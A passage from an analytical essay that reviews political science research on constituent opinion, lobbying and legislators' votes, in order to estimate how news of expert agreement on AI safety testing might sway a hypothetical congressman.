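However, Enns does not claim to have shown that rich and poor have equal influence. In another simulation, the government responded only to the affluent, and his corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31. The correction may also remove part of the influence that Gilens wanted to measure, if proposals that the affluent prefer pass more often because politicians listen to the affluent. Enns suggests that these proposals may instead pass more often because they fit better with what lobbies, the very rich or politicians themselves want, but he regards the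 question as open. He concludes that nobody can use these data to tell which income group politicians follow.

Researchers can instead compare the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions are almost unrelated to public opinion. Enns did this and found that the two predicted policy about equally well, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups (on a different scale from those above). When he split the groups, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant.

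This result is the most useful one for estimating what a consensus message might do, since such a message would reach people at all income levels. It doesn't refute Gilens and Page, because general opinion correlates with affluent opinion at 0.95, and the public's coefficient could still mostly reflect the influence of the affluent.

### Votes, donors and the very rich

Most of the studies of legislators' votes that Enns reviews found less unequal responsiveness. Larry Bartels found unequal responsiveness in the Senate, but in the House he couldn't rule out that members responded equally to people of all incomes. Bhatti and Erikson repeated his Senate analysis with much larger samples and found no evidence of a difference. In California, Brunner, Ross and Washington compared state legislators' votes with those of residents of the richest and poorest neighborhoods on the same 77 proposals,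 and did not find that lower-income people were less well represented.

Enns also cites work by Lax, Phillips and Zelizer and by Elkjær and Klitgaard, among others, as evidence that whose preferences predict policy depends on the issue, the place and the party in power. He adds that policy sometimes best matches the views of middle-income people or even the poor. Party makes Hodge's vote harder to interpret, because a Republican who votes with his affluent constituents may simply be voting with his Republican ones.

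We can learn little from these results about millionaires and billionaires. Gilens and Page defend using the 90th percentile as a stand-in for them by citing a 2011 survey, in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But the top 10 percent presumably includes the top 2 percent, which would raise the 0.91 figure. Enns objects that people at the 90th percentile resemble the middle far more than the very rich. Some political networks of wealthy donors expect members to give more each year than an "affluent" family earns.

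Both sides suspect that the very rich have unusual influence. Page and Gilens wrote in 2017 that much of the influence they had detected probably belonged to a tiny group who can give thousands or millions of dollars to campaigns. Washington Monthly also says big donors and corporate lobbyists have far more sway than ordinary voters. This is plausible, but nobody can test it with the 1,779 survey questions, because polls hardly ever reach such people.

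### When the public agrees and an industry is divided

Rich and middle-income Americans have similar views on most government spending. From 1973 to 2008, according to Enns and Wlezien, net support for more spending on defense, health, education, the environment and crime differed by only about 5 points between the top and bottom thirds of earners. Welfare was the exception, with a gap of more than 30 points. Income groups also tend to change their minds together. Movement shared by all of them accounted for 84 percent of the variation in public mood across groups and years.

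Suppose the same is true of AI safety tests, and that news of expert agreement raises support by 2 points among both rich and middle-income voters. The estimated effect on policy then hardly depends on which group has more influence. In Gilens and Page's model, raising affluent support from 20 to 80 percent adds 27 points to the chance of adoption, or 0.45 points for each point of support. A 2-point rise would add about 0.9 points, close to the earlier estimate based on overall public opinion. But Gilens and Page say rich and average citizens tend to disagree about regulating corporations, so support could still split by income once a bill imposes costs on companies.

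The positions of companies and other organized groups would matter much more. Suppose 80 percent of affluent voters favor Hodge's bill, five interest groups strongly oppose it and none supports it. Adding the published effects together gives the bill about a 30 percent chance, so the lobbies cancel out all the advantage of its popularity. If two other groups strongly support it, the chance rises to about 39 percent, and with five on each side it reaches 45 percent. Winning over two groups would thus raise the bill's chance about ten times as much as the consensus message would.

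These figures are only a rough guide. A group may join a side because it expects that side to win, in which case its support would not explain the win. The formula also gives every group the same weight, however much it spends on lobbying or elections, and the data end in 2002, before most of today's AI companies existed. Still, Gilens and Page found that business groups owe much of their influence to their numbers and to how rarely they oppose each other. Individually, they were about as influential as mass-membership organizations. If AI companies disagree publicly about safety tests, the industry loses part of the advantage of being united, and experts may help a bill more by persuading some of those companies to support it than by persuading a few more voters.

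## Votes on single issues: Supreme Court nominees, gay rights and the 2010 health care law

Gilens and Page studied policies rather than votes. To see how much a member like Dale Hodge heeds his own district, researchers compare members' recorded votes on a single issue with opinion on that issue in their states or districts. The best of these studies cover votes that millions of people followed, so their estimates need some adjustment before being applied to a bill on AI testing.

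### Estimating opinion in one state or district

National polls interview too few people in most states to say anything about them. Even eight national polls about John Roberts, nominated to the Supreme Court in 2005, include fewer than 50 people in each of 15 states, and only nine in Wyoming. Since the late 1990s researchers have dealt with this by using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Kastellec, Lax and Phillips, in *Public Opinion and Senate Confirmation of Supreme Court Nominees*, used it in 2010 as follows:

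1. Collect national polls that asked about a nominee and recorded each person's state, sex, race, age and education.
2. Fit a model that predicts a person's answer from these characteristics. Older people in Ohio help to predict what older people in Wyoming think. If a state has few respondents, the model relies more on its region, its share of religious conservatives and its general ideology.
3. Predict support for every type of person in every state. Six combinations of race and sex, four age groups and four levels of education make 96 types per state.
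4. Look up in the census how many people of each type live in the state, and average the predictions using those numbers as weights.

Here is the last step for Hodge's district, with four invented types instead of 96.

| Type of adult | Share of the district | Predicted support for safety tests | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, with a degree | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| Under 45, no degree | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
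| 45 or over, with a degree | 20% | 65% | 13 points |
| 45 or over, no degree | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Whole district | 100% | | 60% |

The results come close to real state polls, but the method can only detect differences that its predictors capture. If a local employer replaced half its staff with AI and the district turned against the industry, a model based on age, race, education and past voting would mostly miss that shift in opinion.

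Public opinion is harder to estimate for congressional districts than for states, because many polls don't record the respondent's district. To study votes on gay rights, Krimmel, Lax and Phillips (2016, *Gay Rights in Congress*) measured how opinion varied with presidential voting across states and assumed the same pattern held across districts. On three issues where they could check, this gave results very similar to those from polls that did record the district.

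### Supreme Court nominees

Kastellec and colleagues studied 891 votes that senators cast on whether to confirm nine Supreme Court nominees between 1981 and 2006. They adjusted for each nominee's qualifications, the ideological distance between nominee and senator, the senator's party and the nominating president's political strength.

Home-state support for a nominee mattered most for senators who had other reasons to vote no. When support rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the probability that an ideologically distant senator would vote yes rose from under 10 percent to nearly 80 percent. Judging by the published state estimates, support differed by about 25 percentage points between those two levels, so each point corresponded to an increase of a little under 3 percentage points in the probability of a yes vote. For senators ideologically close to the nominee,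 the probability rose only from 85 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers also used their model to predict how the Senate would have voted if a nominee had been as popular in each state as another nominee. The last column of the table shows the change in votes divided by the difference between the two nominees' average support across the states.

| Nominee | Predicted yes votes | If as popular as | Predicted yes votes | Difference in support | Votes per point |
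|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bork (1987) | 43 | Alito | 54 | +16 | 0.7 |
| Clarence Thomas (1991) | 52 | Bork | 40 | −17 | 0.7 |
| Samuel Alito (2006) | 59 | Bork | 54 | −16 | 0.3 |
| Harriet Miers (2005, withdrawn) | 32 | Alito | 53 | +15 | 1.4 |

With 100 senators, 0.7 votes per point means the average senator became 0.7 points more likely to vote yes. That is much less than 3 points because most senators were almost certain to vote one way or the other. Alito would have lost few votes even with Bork's popularity, since his party had a comfortable majority. The Miers figure is the least reliable, because the Senate never voted on her and the researchers had to guess how weak a nominee she was in other respects.

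After finishing their analysis, they checked the model by using it to predict the votes on Sonia Sotomayor, whom the Senate confirmed in 2009. It got 93 of 99 right, only three more than guessing that every Democrat would vote yes and every Republican no.

Senators within two years of reelection did not respond more strongly to opinion than other senators did. The researchers conclude that senators care about keeping their constituents' support in the long run. This is possible, since opponents can use a vote against a senator many years later. Arlen Specter, a Republican, voted against Bork in 1987, and a primary opponent was still attacking him for it in 2004. But the same result would appear if opinion in a state were merely correlated with other influences on its senators.

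### The senator's own party

A state's average opinion combines the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents, who often disagree about a nominee. In *Polarizing the Electoral Connection* (2015), Kastellec, Lax and colleagues estimated the opinion of each separately. The census doesn't record party, so they first used polls to estimate how many people in each demographic group belonged to each party. Their data cover 991 votes on ten nominees. The table shows how often senators voted yes.

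| | Most voters in the state in favor | Most voters in the state opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Most of the senator's own party's voters in favor** | 90% | 82% |
| **Most of the senator's own party's voters opposed** | 27% | 4% |

Senators did what their own party's voters wanted 87 percent of the time. When those voters disagreed with the state as a whole, senators sided with their party's voters 75 percent of the time. Twenty-nine Republican senators came from states where a majority supported Sotomayor but most Republicans did not, and 20 of them voted against her. Depending on the model, a new supporter in the senator's own party had up to six times as much effect as one outside it.

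A campaign that wants to change Hodge's vote should therefore try hardest to persuade voters in his own party. If news of expert agreement raised support in his district by 4 points, but the whole gain came from the other party's voters, he could probably ignore it. The climate experiments are mildly encouraging because the consensus message worked on people other than liberals too.

Some of this agreement may come from voters copying their senators, but these data can't show how much. A Republican who knows little about Sotomayor, for example, might oppose her because Republican senators do.

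### Gay rights in Congress

Krimmel and colleagues studied 23 votes on gay rights between 1993 and 2010, on subjects such as marriage, military service and discrimination at work. When public support in a district or state was at its average level, one more percentage point of support was associated with a 5-point higher probability that a member voted for gay rights. Adjusting for the member's general ideology reduces the coefficient by about a quarter, which would make the effect 3 or 4 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because researchers measure ideology from members' votes, which constituents could have influenced.

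These figures compare members from different places. The study also followed the same members over time, which is closer to what a campaign needs to know. In 78 cases, a member voted against gay rights when most constituents were opposed, then voted on the same issue again after most had become supportive. Democrats switched in 14 of 23 cases and Republicans in 2 of 55. Constituents may not account for all the Democratic switches, because the party's leaders and activists were also pressing members to support gay rights.

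Large majorities in a district often weren't enough to win its member's vote. In 2007 the House voted on a ban on employment discrimination against gay people. Support averaged 73 percent across districts, and 99 percent of districts had a majority in favor, but only 56 percent of members voted for it. A member was as likely to vote yes as no when about 71 percent of the district was in favor. Polls on AI regulation show similar majorities, but that level of support doesn't guarantee a majority in the House.

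*The Power of Equality?* (Bishin, Freebourn and Teten 2021) extended the record to 2019 and found a "striking absence of policy" from Congress despite two decades of growing public support for gay rights. State legislatures, referendums and courts did more. Congress passed a law recognizing same-sex marriages in December 2022, when national support was around 70 percent. Twelve Republican senators and 39 Republican House members voted for it, but most of their party voted no.

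### How often legislators and laws match the majority

Overall, 68 percent of the votes on gay rights matched majority opinion in the member's district or state. Matsusaka found a 66 percent match for state legislators voting on laws that later went to a referendum. Both figures are less than 20 points above the 50 percent expected by chance. On gay rights, the rate was 86 percent where more than 70 percent of constituents took the same side, but such places also tend to elect members who agree with them.

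State laws match public opinion less often than legislators' votes do. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in every state and found that a state's policy matched majority opinion there only about half the time. States were still much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it. Both can be true if legislatures respond to opinion but need 60 or 65 percent support before they act.

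Lax and Phillips found that policy was more responsive to public opinion, and more often in line with the majority, on salient issues. This seems plausible, but policy often differs from majority opinion even on those issues. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found that states had the majority's preferred policy 59 percent of the time on ten high-profile issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* used newer data on seven salient health and immigration policies and found some improvement. It also found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

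### What a vote can cost at the polls

If legislators follow public opinion because they fear losing elections, some of those who ignore it should lose. The best-known test is the vote on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. The House passed it in March 2010 by 219 to 212. No Republican voted for it, and 34 Democrats voted against it. That November, the Democrats lost 63 seats and their majority.

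In *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), Brendan Nyhan and four other political scientists compared Democrats who voted for the 2010 health care law with similar Democrats who voted against it. They estimated that a yes vote lowered a member's vote share in November by roughly 8 percentage points. In their simulations, Democrats would have kept about 25 more seats if those in competitive districts had voted no, which might have saved their majority.

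Eight points would be an enormous loss from one vote. But members chose how to vote, and many of the Democrats who voted no were conservatives who had spent years building a reputation at home separate from their party's. The comparison may not fully adjust for that. Some Democrats who voted no also lost, including Gene Taylor of Mississippi and Ike Skelton of Missouri.

Nyhan and his coauthors also studied why supporting the law lost members so many votes. Constituents saw members who had supported it as more liberal, and this accounted for most of the loss. The health care vote was a clear sign of ideology because it divided the parties completely. A vote on AI testing would be a much weaker sign of whether Hodge is liberal or conservative unless the parties took opposite sides on it.

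A broader study gives more reason to think that voters punish members for their records. *Out of Step, Out of Office* (2002), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan, found that in House elections from 1956 to 1996, members who voted with their party more often received a smaller share of the vote and were more likely to lose, after adjusting for how liberal or conservative their district was. This was true even of members in apparently safe seats. But the study measured members' overall records, and House members cast around a thousand recorded votes in a two-year term, so a single vote on AI would hardly change the average.

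Voters can punish a representative for a vote only if they have some idea how he or she voted. For *Constituents' Responses to Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (2010), Stephen Ansolabehere and Philip Jones asked people how they would have voted on several important bills and how they thought their representative had voted. Nearly everyone had a preference, and most people's beliefs at least partly reflected how their representative had actually voted. People were more likely to approve of their representative if they believed he or she had voted as they wanted.

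However, these beliefs reflected the parties' reputations as well as the actual votes. Guessing from party works well only when members vote with their party. If Hodge broke with his party to support safety tests, many of the bill's supporters would assume that he had opposed it and give him no credit. An organization could tell them how he had voted, but that would cost money.

Primary elections may be more dangerous for a member because the voters are fewer and more partisan. Senator Alan Dixon of Illinois lost the 1992 Democratic primary to Carol Moseley Braun, who was almost unknown and campaigned mainly against his vote to confirm Thomas. In an experiment by Badas and Simas, Republicans were more likely to choose a primary candidate who made confirming conservative justices a priority, but among Democrats, a candidate who made the Court a priority could lose support.

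### When voters follow their politician

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz argues that much of the apparent agreement between voters and politicians comes from voters changing their minds to match the politicians. He used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, so he could compare people's views on a policy before a campaign made it prominent with their views after they learned where the candidates stood.

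Lenz found that people mostly adopt the policy views of politicians they already prefer, rather than moving toward politicians who share their views. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore attacked the idea. Few people switched candidates because of it, but those who already preferred one candidate tended to adopt his position. Lenz did find that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

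This is strong evidence because the timing of people's views shows which came first, something a single survey can't do. The estimates from Supreme Court and gay rights votes therefore probably overstate how much constituents influence members, since some constituents will have taken their opinions from those members or their party. If a party leader came out against AI rules, voters whom a consensus message had moved a point or two toward the experts' view might well move back.

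But a legislator can have good reason to worry about losing a group of voters too small for Lenz's surveys to detect. In the earlier example, Hodge lost 1,800 of his district's 300,000 voters by voting no. A survey of 1,000 voters in the district would include about six of those 1,800. In a close race, their votes could decide the result, even if nearly everyone else adopted Hodge's position or never heard about the vote.

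### Opinions that voters do not hold yet

Legislators may also worry about opinions that no poll has measured. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that legislators consider what voters would think if something drew their attention to a vote, which political scientists often call latent opinion. In Arnold's account, voters can punish a member only if they notice a bad effect, connect it with a government decision, and connect that decision with the member's vote. A recorded vote on a simple question makes it easy for a challenger to show voters the last connection.

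Suppose nobody in Hodge's district has asked him about AI testing, and he votes no. The next October, an untested AI system shuts down the local hospital for three days. His opponent runs an advertisement showing the hospital, the date of his vote and a headline saying that nine in ten AI researchers had wanted the tests. If Hodge can imagine this advertisement before he votes, the expert survey may influence him without changing any voter's mind. Legislators often misjudge voters' current opinions, so their guesses about future opinions may be even less accurate.

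I think this is the most promising way for expert agreement to matter on an obscure bill, since voters don't have to follow the issue in advance. But it is very hard to test, because a researcher can explain almost any vote by supposing that the member feared some future reaction. A bill's opponents can also use this method. For example, an AI company might persuade Hodge to imagine an advertisement about a factory that moved abroad because he voted for safety tests.

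### What one point of support is worth

The 2015 Supreme Court study gives the most useful estimates for calculation. When it treats all of a state's voters alike and allows for error in the opinion estimates, its coefficient for support, b, is between 0.09 and 0.13. The effect of one more point of support on the probability of a yes vote, p, is then approximately

b × p × (1 − p).

This is largest when p is 50 percent and shrinks as the senator becomes more certain.

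| Probability of a yes vote at the start | Gain from one more point of support |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 to 3.3 points |
| 25% | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| 10% | 0.8 to 1.2 points |
| 2% | 0.2 to 0.3 points |

A usable estimate is therefore that each additional point of public support raises the probability of a vote in favor by 2 to 3 points for a member who could go either way. The gay rights estimates are higher, at 3 to 5 points, but the small number of Republicans who switched suggests that the effect can be close to zero once a party has taken a firm position. For the average member of a chamber, the range is about 0.3 to 1.4 points, based on the predicted votes for Bork, Thomas, Alito and Miers.

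All of these figures may be too high for an obscure technical bill. Around the time of Alito's confirmation, 88 percent of Americans had an opinion about whether the Senate should confirm him, and 75 percent thought it important that their senators vote the right way. Senators had to vote yes or no on one person and could not use amendments to obscure their position. Few voters will know that a bill on AI testing exists, and a member who opposes it can vote to send it back to committee or support a weaker version and claim to have backed safety. Lax and Phillips's results on salience also suggest that opinion has less influence when people pay less attention. Some of the agreement between opinion and votes in these estimates would also exist even if members ignored their constituents.

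Nobody has measured how much lower the figure should be. For a bill that gets little coverage, it seems reasonable to assume at most half the effect found for Supreme Court nominees, and possibly none. Suppose Hodge starts with a 10 percent chance of voting yes, and the experts' survey raises support in his district by 4 points. His chance would rise to between 14 and 16 percent with the full Supreme Court effect, and to 12 or 13 percent with half of it.

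## Experiments that gave legislators their constituents' opinions

If the experts' survey raises support for safety tests in Dale Hodge's district by 4 points, he can respond only if he finds out. The studies of votes on Supreme Court nominees and gay rights cannot show whether he would find out, because they compare votes with constituents' actual opinions and don't measure what members believed those opinions were. Researchers have tested this step in state legislatures, some by giving randomly chosen members accurate figures on opinion in their own districts and others by arranging for constituents to phone them.

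### A special session in New Mexico

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico had a budget surplus from its natural resources. The legislature met for a special session to consider the governor's proposals for spending it, including a one-time tax rebate. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson used the session for an experiment, which they published in 2011 as *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*

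1. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's proposals.
2. They worked out the results for each legislative district.
3. They chose half of the legislature at random and gave each of those members the results for his or her own district.
4. They compared how often each half voted the way its constituents wanted.

The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. No other study gives such direct evidence that knowing what voters think can change a recorded vote.

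The poll results could push a vote either way. A member who expected 70 percent of her district to want the rebate but learned that only 45 percent did had a new reason to vote no. Accurate polls therefore help a bill only where legislators underestimate its support.

The experiment was also small. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each half had at most 56. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a difference must reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. When an experiment can detect only large effects, the ones it finds tend to be overestimates, so the true effect may well be smaller than the published one.

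Legislators talk to each other, so some in the uninformed half could have heard the results from colleagues. Alexander Coppock reanalyzed the data in 2014 and concluded that this had happened, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson thought. He later found a mistake in his code, which had treated all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. After correcting it, he concluded in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) that there was not enough evidence that second-hand information had changed anyone's behavior. A group that wants legislators to know what their districts think should probably tell each of them directly.

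### A website that few legislators opened

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to inform legislators on a much larger scale. They invited 2,346 state legislators to a website called District Pulse, which showed estimates of public support for eight policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. The estimates came from applying MRP, the statistical method researchers used for the Supreme Court votes, to a large national survey.

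Each legislator could see figures for four of the eight policies, which the researchers picked at random. Some saw figures for their own district, while others saw only figures for their region of the country, which would tell them little about their own voters. The second group served as the placebo group, because its members had been just as willing to open the site.

Only 11 percent of the legislators opened it, despite three rounds of emails and a round of phone calls. The rate was 14 percent among Democrats and 8 percent among Republicans. In a second study, 2.3 percent of legislators opened it.

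Someone with no visible connection to the project then asked the legislators to guess how many of their constituents supported each policy, and how they themselves would vote on it. An early version of the first study gives these results:

| Figures the legislator could see | Average error in guessing district support | Would vote with a clear majority of the district |
|---|---|---|
| For their own district | 17.5 points | 81.4% |
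| For their region only | 15.8 points | 82.6% |
| None on that policy | 17.9 points | 81.5% |

Legislators who had seen figures on their constituents' opinions were no better at estimating those opinions two weeks or more later. But only 22 percent of those who opened the site, fewer than 60 people, answered the survey. The estimates are so imprecise that seeing the figures could have reduced the average error by as much as 6 points, or a third. The experiment is much better evidence that legislators don't look at polling than that they learn nothing from it.

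### Why the two results differ

The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on the proposals in the survey, while visitors to District Pulse had no particular vote ahead of them. A busy legislator has little reason to look up her district's opinion of the minimum wage when she isn't being asked to vote on changing the wage.

Butler and Nickerson also gave legislators the survey results directly, whereas Kalla and Porter asked them to log in with a password to see them. This alone could account for much of the difference in findings. If 11 percent of legislators read the results, and reading them changed 20 percent of those legislators' votes, the effect across all legislators would be only about 2 percentage points.

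The rebate was a new question, so few members could have had a long record on it. Most of the policies on District Pulse were old and prominent, and a legislator who has campaigned against abortion for ten years will not reverse her position because of a website. She may not believe the figure either. In *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree* (2016), Butler and Adam Dynes found that officials tend to assume constituents who disagree with them know less about the issue.

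Even on these familiar issues, legislators' guesses about their constituents' opinions were wrong by 18 points on average. Few of them looked at the polling, perhaps because they thought they already knew what it would show. If so, polling on an unfamiliar subject would be more welcome.

The two experiments also differed in that Butler and Nickerson recorded real votes, while Kalla and Porter relied on a survey. A legislator might vote differently the day after reading a poll but be unable to recall its result a month later.

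Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A bill on AI testing is closer to the rebate in novelty but less likely to come up in a special session on a single subject. Hodge would probably pay most attention to a poll of his district that arrived in the week of the vote.

A legislator who learns his constituents' opinions could still respond by trying to change them. Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* reports two experiments in which state legislators wrote to constituents to explain positions those constituents opposed. The letters moved opinion significantly toward the legislator's view.

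### How wrong legislators and their staff are

The errors in the District Pulse survey are not unusual. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron collected 11,803 guesses about constituents' opinions from American politicians. Their main survey, in 2014, covered 1,858 sitting state legislators and candidates. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Republicans overestimated more than Democrats, even when the two came from the same district, so differences between the places the parties represent can't fully explain the gap.

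Legislators may misjudge opinion in their districts partly because some constituents contact them more than others. Broockman and Skovron report that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in recent years, particularly Republican legislators. A member who judges his district by his mail will think it agrees with the most frequent writers more than it does.

Members of Congress rely heavily on their staff to read that mail and meet with lobbyists. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that staff misjudged constituents' opinions too. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more. The groups may have misled them, but staff who already saw their district as pro-business may also have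 been more willing to meet with business lobbyists. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the conservative error outside the United States too, in a majority of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. According to a Niskanen Center podcast, Alexander Furnas found that unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures instead overestimate how much the public agrees with them, whatever their own politics. The same episode describes Adam Thal's finding that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, and that correcting them does not change their opinions.

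These errors are much larger than any effect a consensus message has on public opinion. If a message raises support by 2 points and a legislator's estimate of support in his district is off by 18, he is unlikely to notice the change. But supporters of a popular bill could also gain by correcting errors this large. Suppose Hodge thinks 45 percent of his voters want safety tests, when 60 percent do. An accurate poll could raise his estimate by 15 points without changing any voter's mind, whereas the experts' survey would add only 4 points to the true figure. Where polls already show large majorities for AI regulation, telling legislators about those majorities may achieve more than persuading additional voters.

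This depends on legislators underestimating support for AI rules, which none of these studies measured. Legislators overestimate their constituents' conservatism on issues that have long divided the parties, such as guns and health care. On a newer issue like AI, they might estimate support accurately or overestimate it.

### Twenty-two phone calls

Voters can also make their opinions known without a poll, by calling their legislators. In 2011, a health organization in Michigan was campaigning for a law that would require every public school to have a policy against bullying. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) used the campaign to test whether calls from constituents affect votes. They randomly assigned the state's legislators to four groups. Legislators in one group were to receive no calls, and those in the other three were to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls each over two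 weeks, depending on their group.

A consulting firm phoned people in the chosen districts and told them about Matt Epling, a middle school student who had killed himself after older students assaulted him. It asked whether they would tell their legislator to vote for the bill, and connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. The legislators therefore heard only from constituents who supported the bill, and who might never have called on their own.

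Being in a group that received calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Bergan (2015) reports that the number of calls made no further difference. He suggests that a handful is enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues. Michigan has only 148 legislators, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the effects of 22 calls and 65.

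The effect did not clearly depend on the legislator's party, seniority or margin at the last election. Bergan and Cole tested ten such characteristics, and only the difference between the parties was statistically significant on its own. Ten independent tests have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, and the party difference was no longer significant after a correction for this.

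A Michigan House district has about 90,000 residents, so 22 calls are almost no evidence of what most of them think. They do show that some people care enough to call and might remember the vote later. An expert survey that left support in Hodge's district at 60 percent but helped a campaign recruit 22 callers might affect his vote more than one that persuaded thousands of people who never contacted him.

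Bergan warns that the bill got little press coverage and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expects calls to matter less on prominent, polarized issues. A member of Congress also represents about eight times as many people as a Michigan House member and hears from them far more often. And the AI industry could pay for its own calls about an AI bill.

In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan found that emailing legislators about a bill also significantly increased votes for it. In *Contacting your legislator?*, he writes that such efforts are "more consequential than many people realize." *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it takes 17,000 messages to change the outcome of a vote in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The author considers none of the underlying evidence strong. The estimate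 for Congress is especially uncertain because both experiments took place in state legislatures.

People who contact legislators are also not a cross-section of the public. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their state influence them more than other residents do. If news of expert agreement mostly persuades people who pay little attention to politics, legislators may never hear from them.

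### Experts and lobbyists who go straight to the legislator

Experts can reach legislators without going through voters. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked for a group of legislators in a southern state, described on another Niskanen Center podcast how he briefed about 75 members, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 real ones. The briefings made members about 5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill, which fewer than 10 percent would normally have done.

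Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then tested whether lobbyists could do the same. *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states, none of which found a significant effect. In the first, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature met with randomly chosen members to discuss bills on veterans' affairs. The members he met cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. When a legislative staffer gave other members the same information, they cosponsored 26.7 percent.

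The researchers conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. This is believable, but the evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the staffer had by chance covered more of the bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces his effect to 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so he may have had no effect either.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and counted how many posted a message of support on Twitter. Almost none did, whether or not they had received the lobbyists' research. In two of the three, legislators in the control group also got an email asking for a post, so these two tested only the effect of adding the research. None of the four experiments measured votes.

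Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alan Yan in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This fits the Michigan result and suggests that it matters who calls.

The closest test on AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and randomly varied whether the email contained expert information, a story or only background on the think tank. They counted how many offices clicked on links, how many registered for a webinar on AI policy and how many attended it.

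Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to each of the others. The emails worked equally well whether they presented AI as an ethical problem or as technological competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more to both kinds of email, which again suggests that information works best where legislators have not yet formed a view.

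A click on an email is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An office can attend a webinar and still oppose every bill discussed there, and the staff who open the emails may never mention them to the legislator. The experiment also took place in late 2021, as Schiff and Schiff note in a blog post, about a year before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject. Legislators now receive far more material about AI, so another email may attract less interest.

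The emails also reached legislators without going through voters. To compare this direct route with the one through public opinion, researchers could, just before a recorded vote on an AI bill, give some legislators a summary of what AI experts think, others a poll of their own district, a third group both, and a control group neither. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

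## Climate change in the US Congress from 1997 to 2025

Each study so far has tested one or two links in the chain from experts to votes. Climate change makes it possible to follow all four links, because scientists have agreed on the main point for decades, Gallup has polled Americans about it since 1989, and members of Congress have cast roll-call votes on it. The table compares four votes with public opinion and the conclusions of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. The polling figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, except the 40 percent for 2025, which Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported from that year's Gallup poll.

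| Year | Latest IPCC conclusion | US public | Recorded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate | 25% expected warming to threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime | Byrd-Hagel resolution: Senate 95–0 |
| 2009 | Humans "very likely" caused most recent warming | About a third worried "a great deal" (typical for 2009–2016) | Waxman-Markey bill: House 219–212, no Senate vote |
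| 2022 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | At least 40% worried a great deal | Inflation Reduction Act: Senate 51–50, House 220–207 |
| 2025 | The same | 40% worried a great deal, and 48% expected a threat in their lifetime | Law cutting back the 2022 credits: Senate 51–50, House 218–214 |

Between 1997 and 2025, scientists became much more certain about climate change and the public became somewhat more concerned, but votes in Congress did not follow either trend. They went from unanimous to almost entirely partisan, and Congress reversed itself between 2022 and 2025, although the science had not changed and national opinion had changed little.

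Awareness of the expert consensus has reached only about half the public, so even the first link in this route is incomplete. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues found in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) that 54 percent of Americans know that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 25 percent believe scientists disagree a lot about it. Only 39 percent hear about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57 percent a few years earlier.

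### The unanimous vote of 1997

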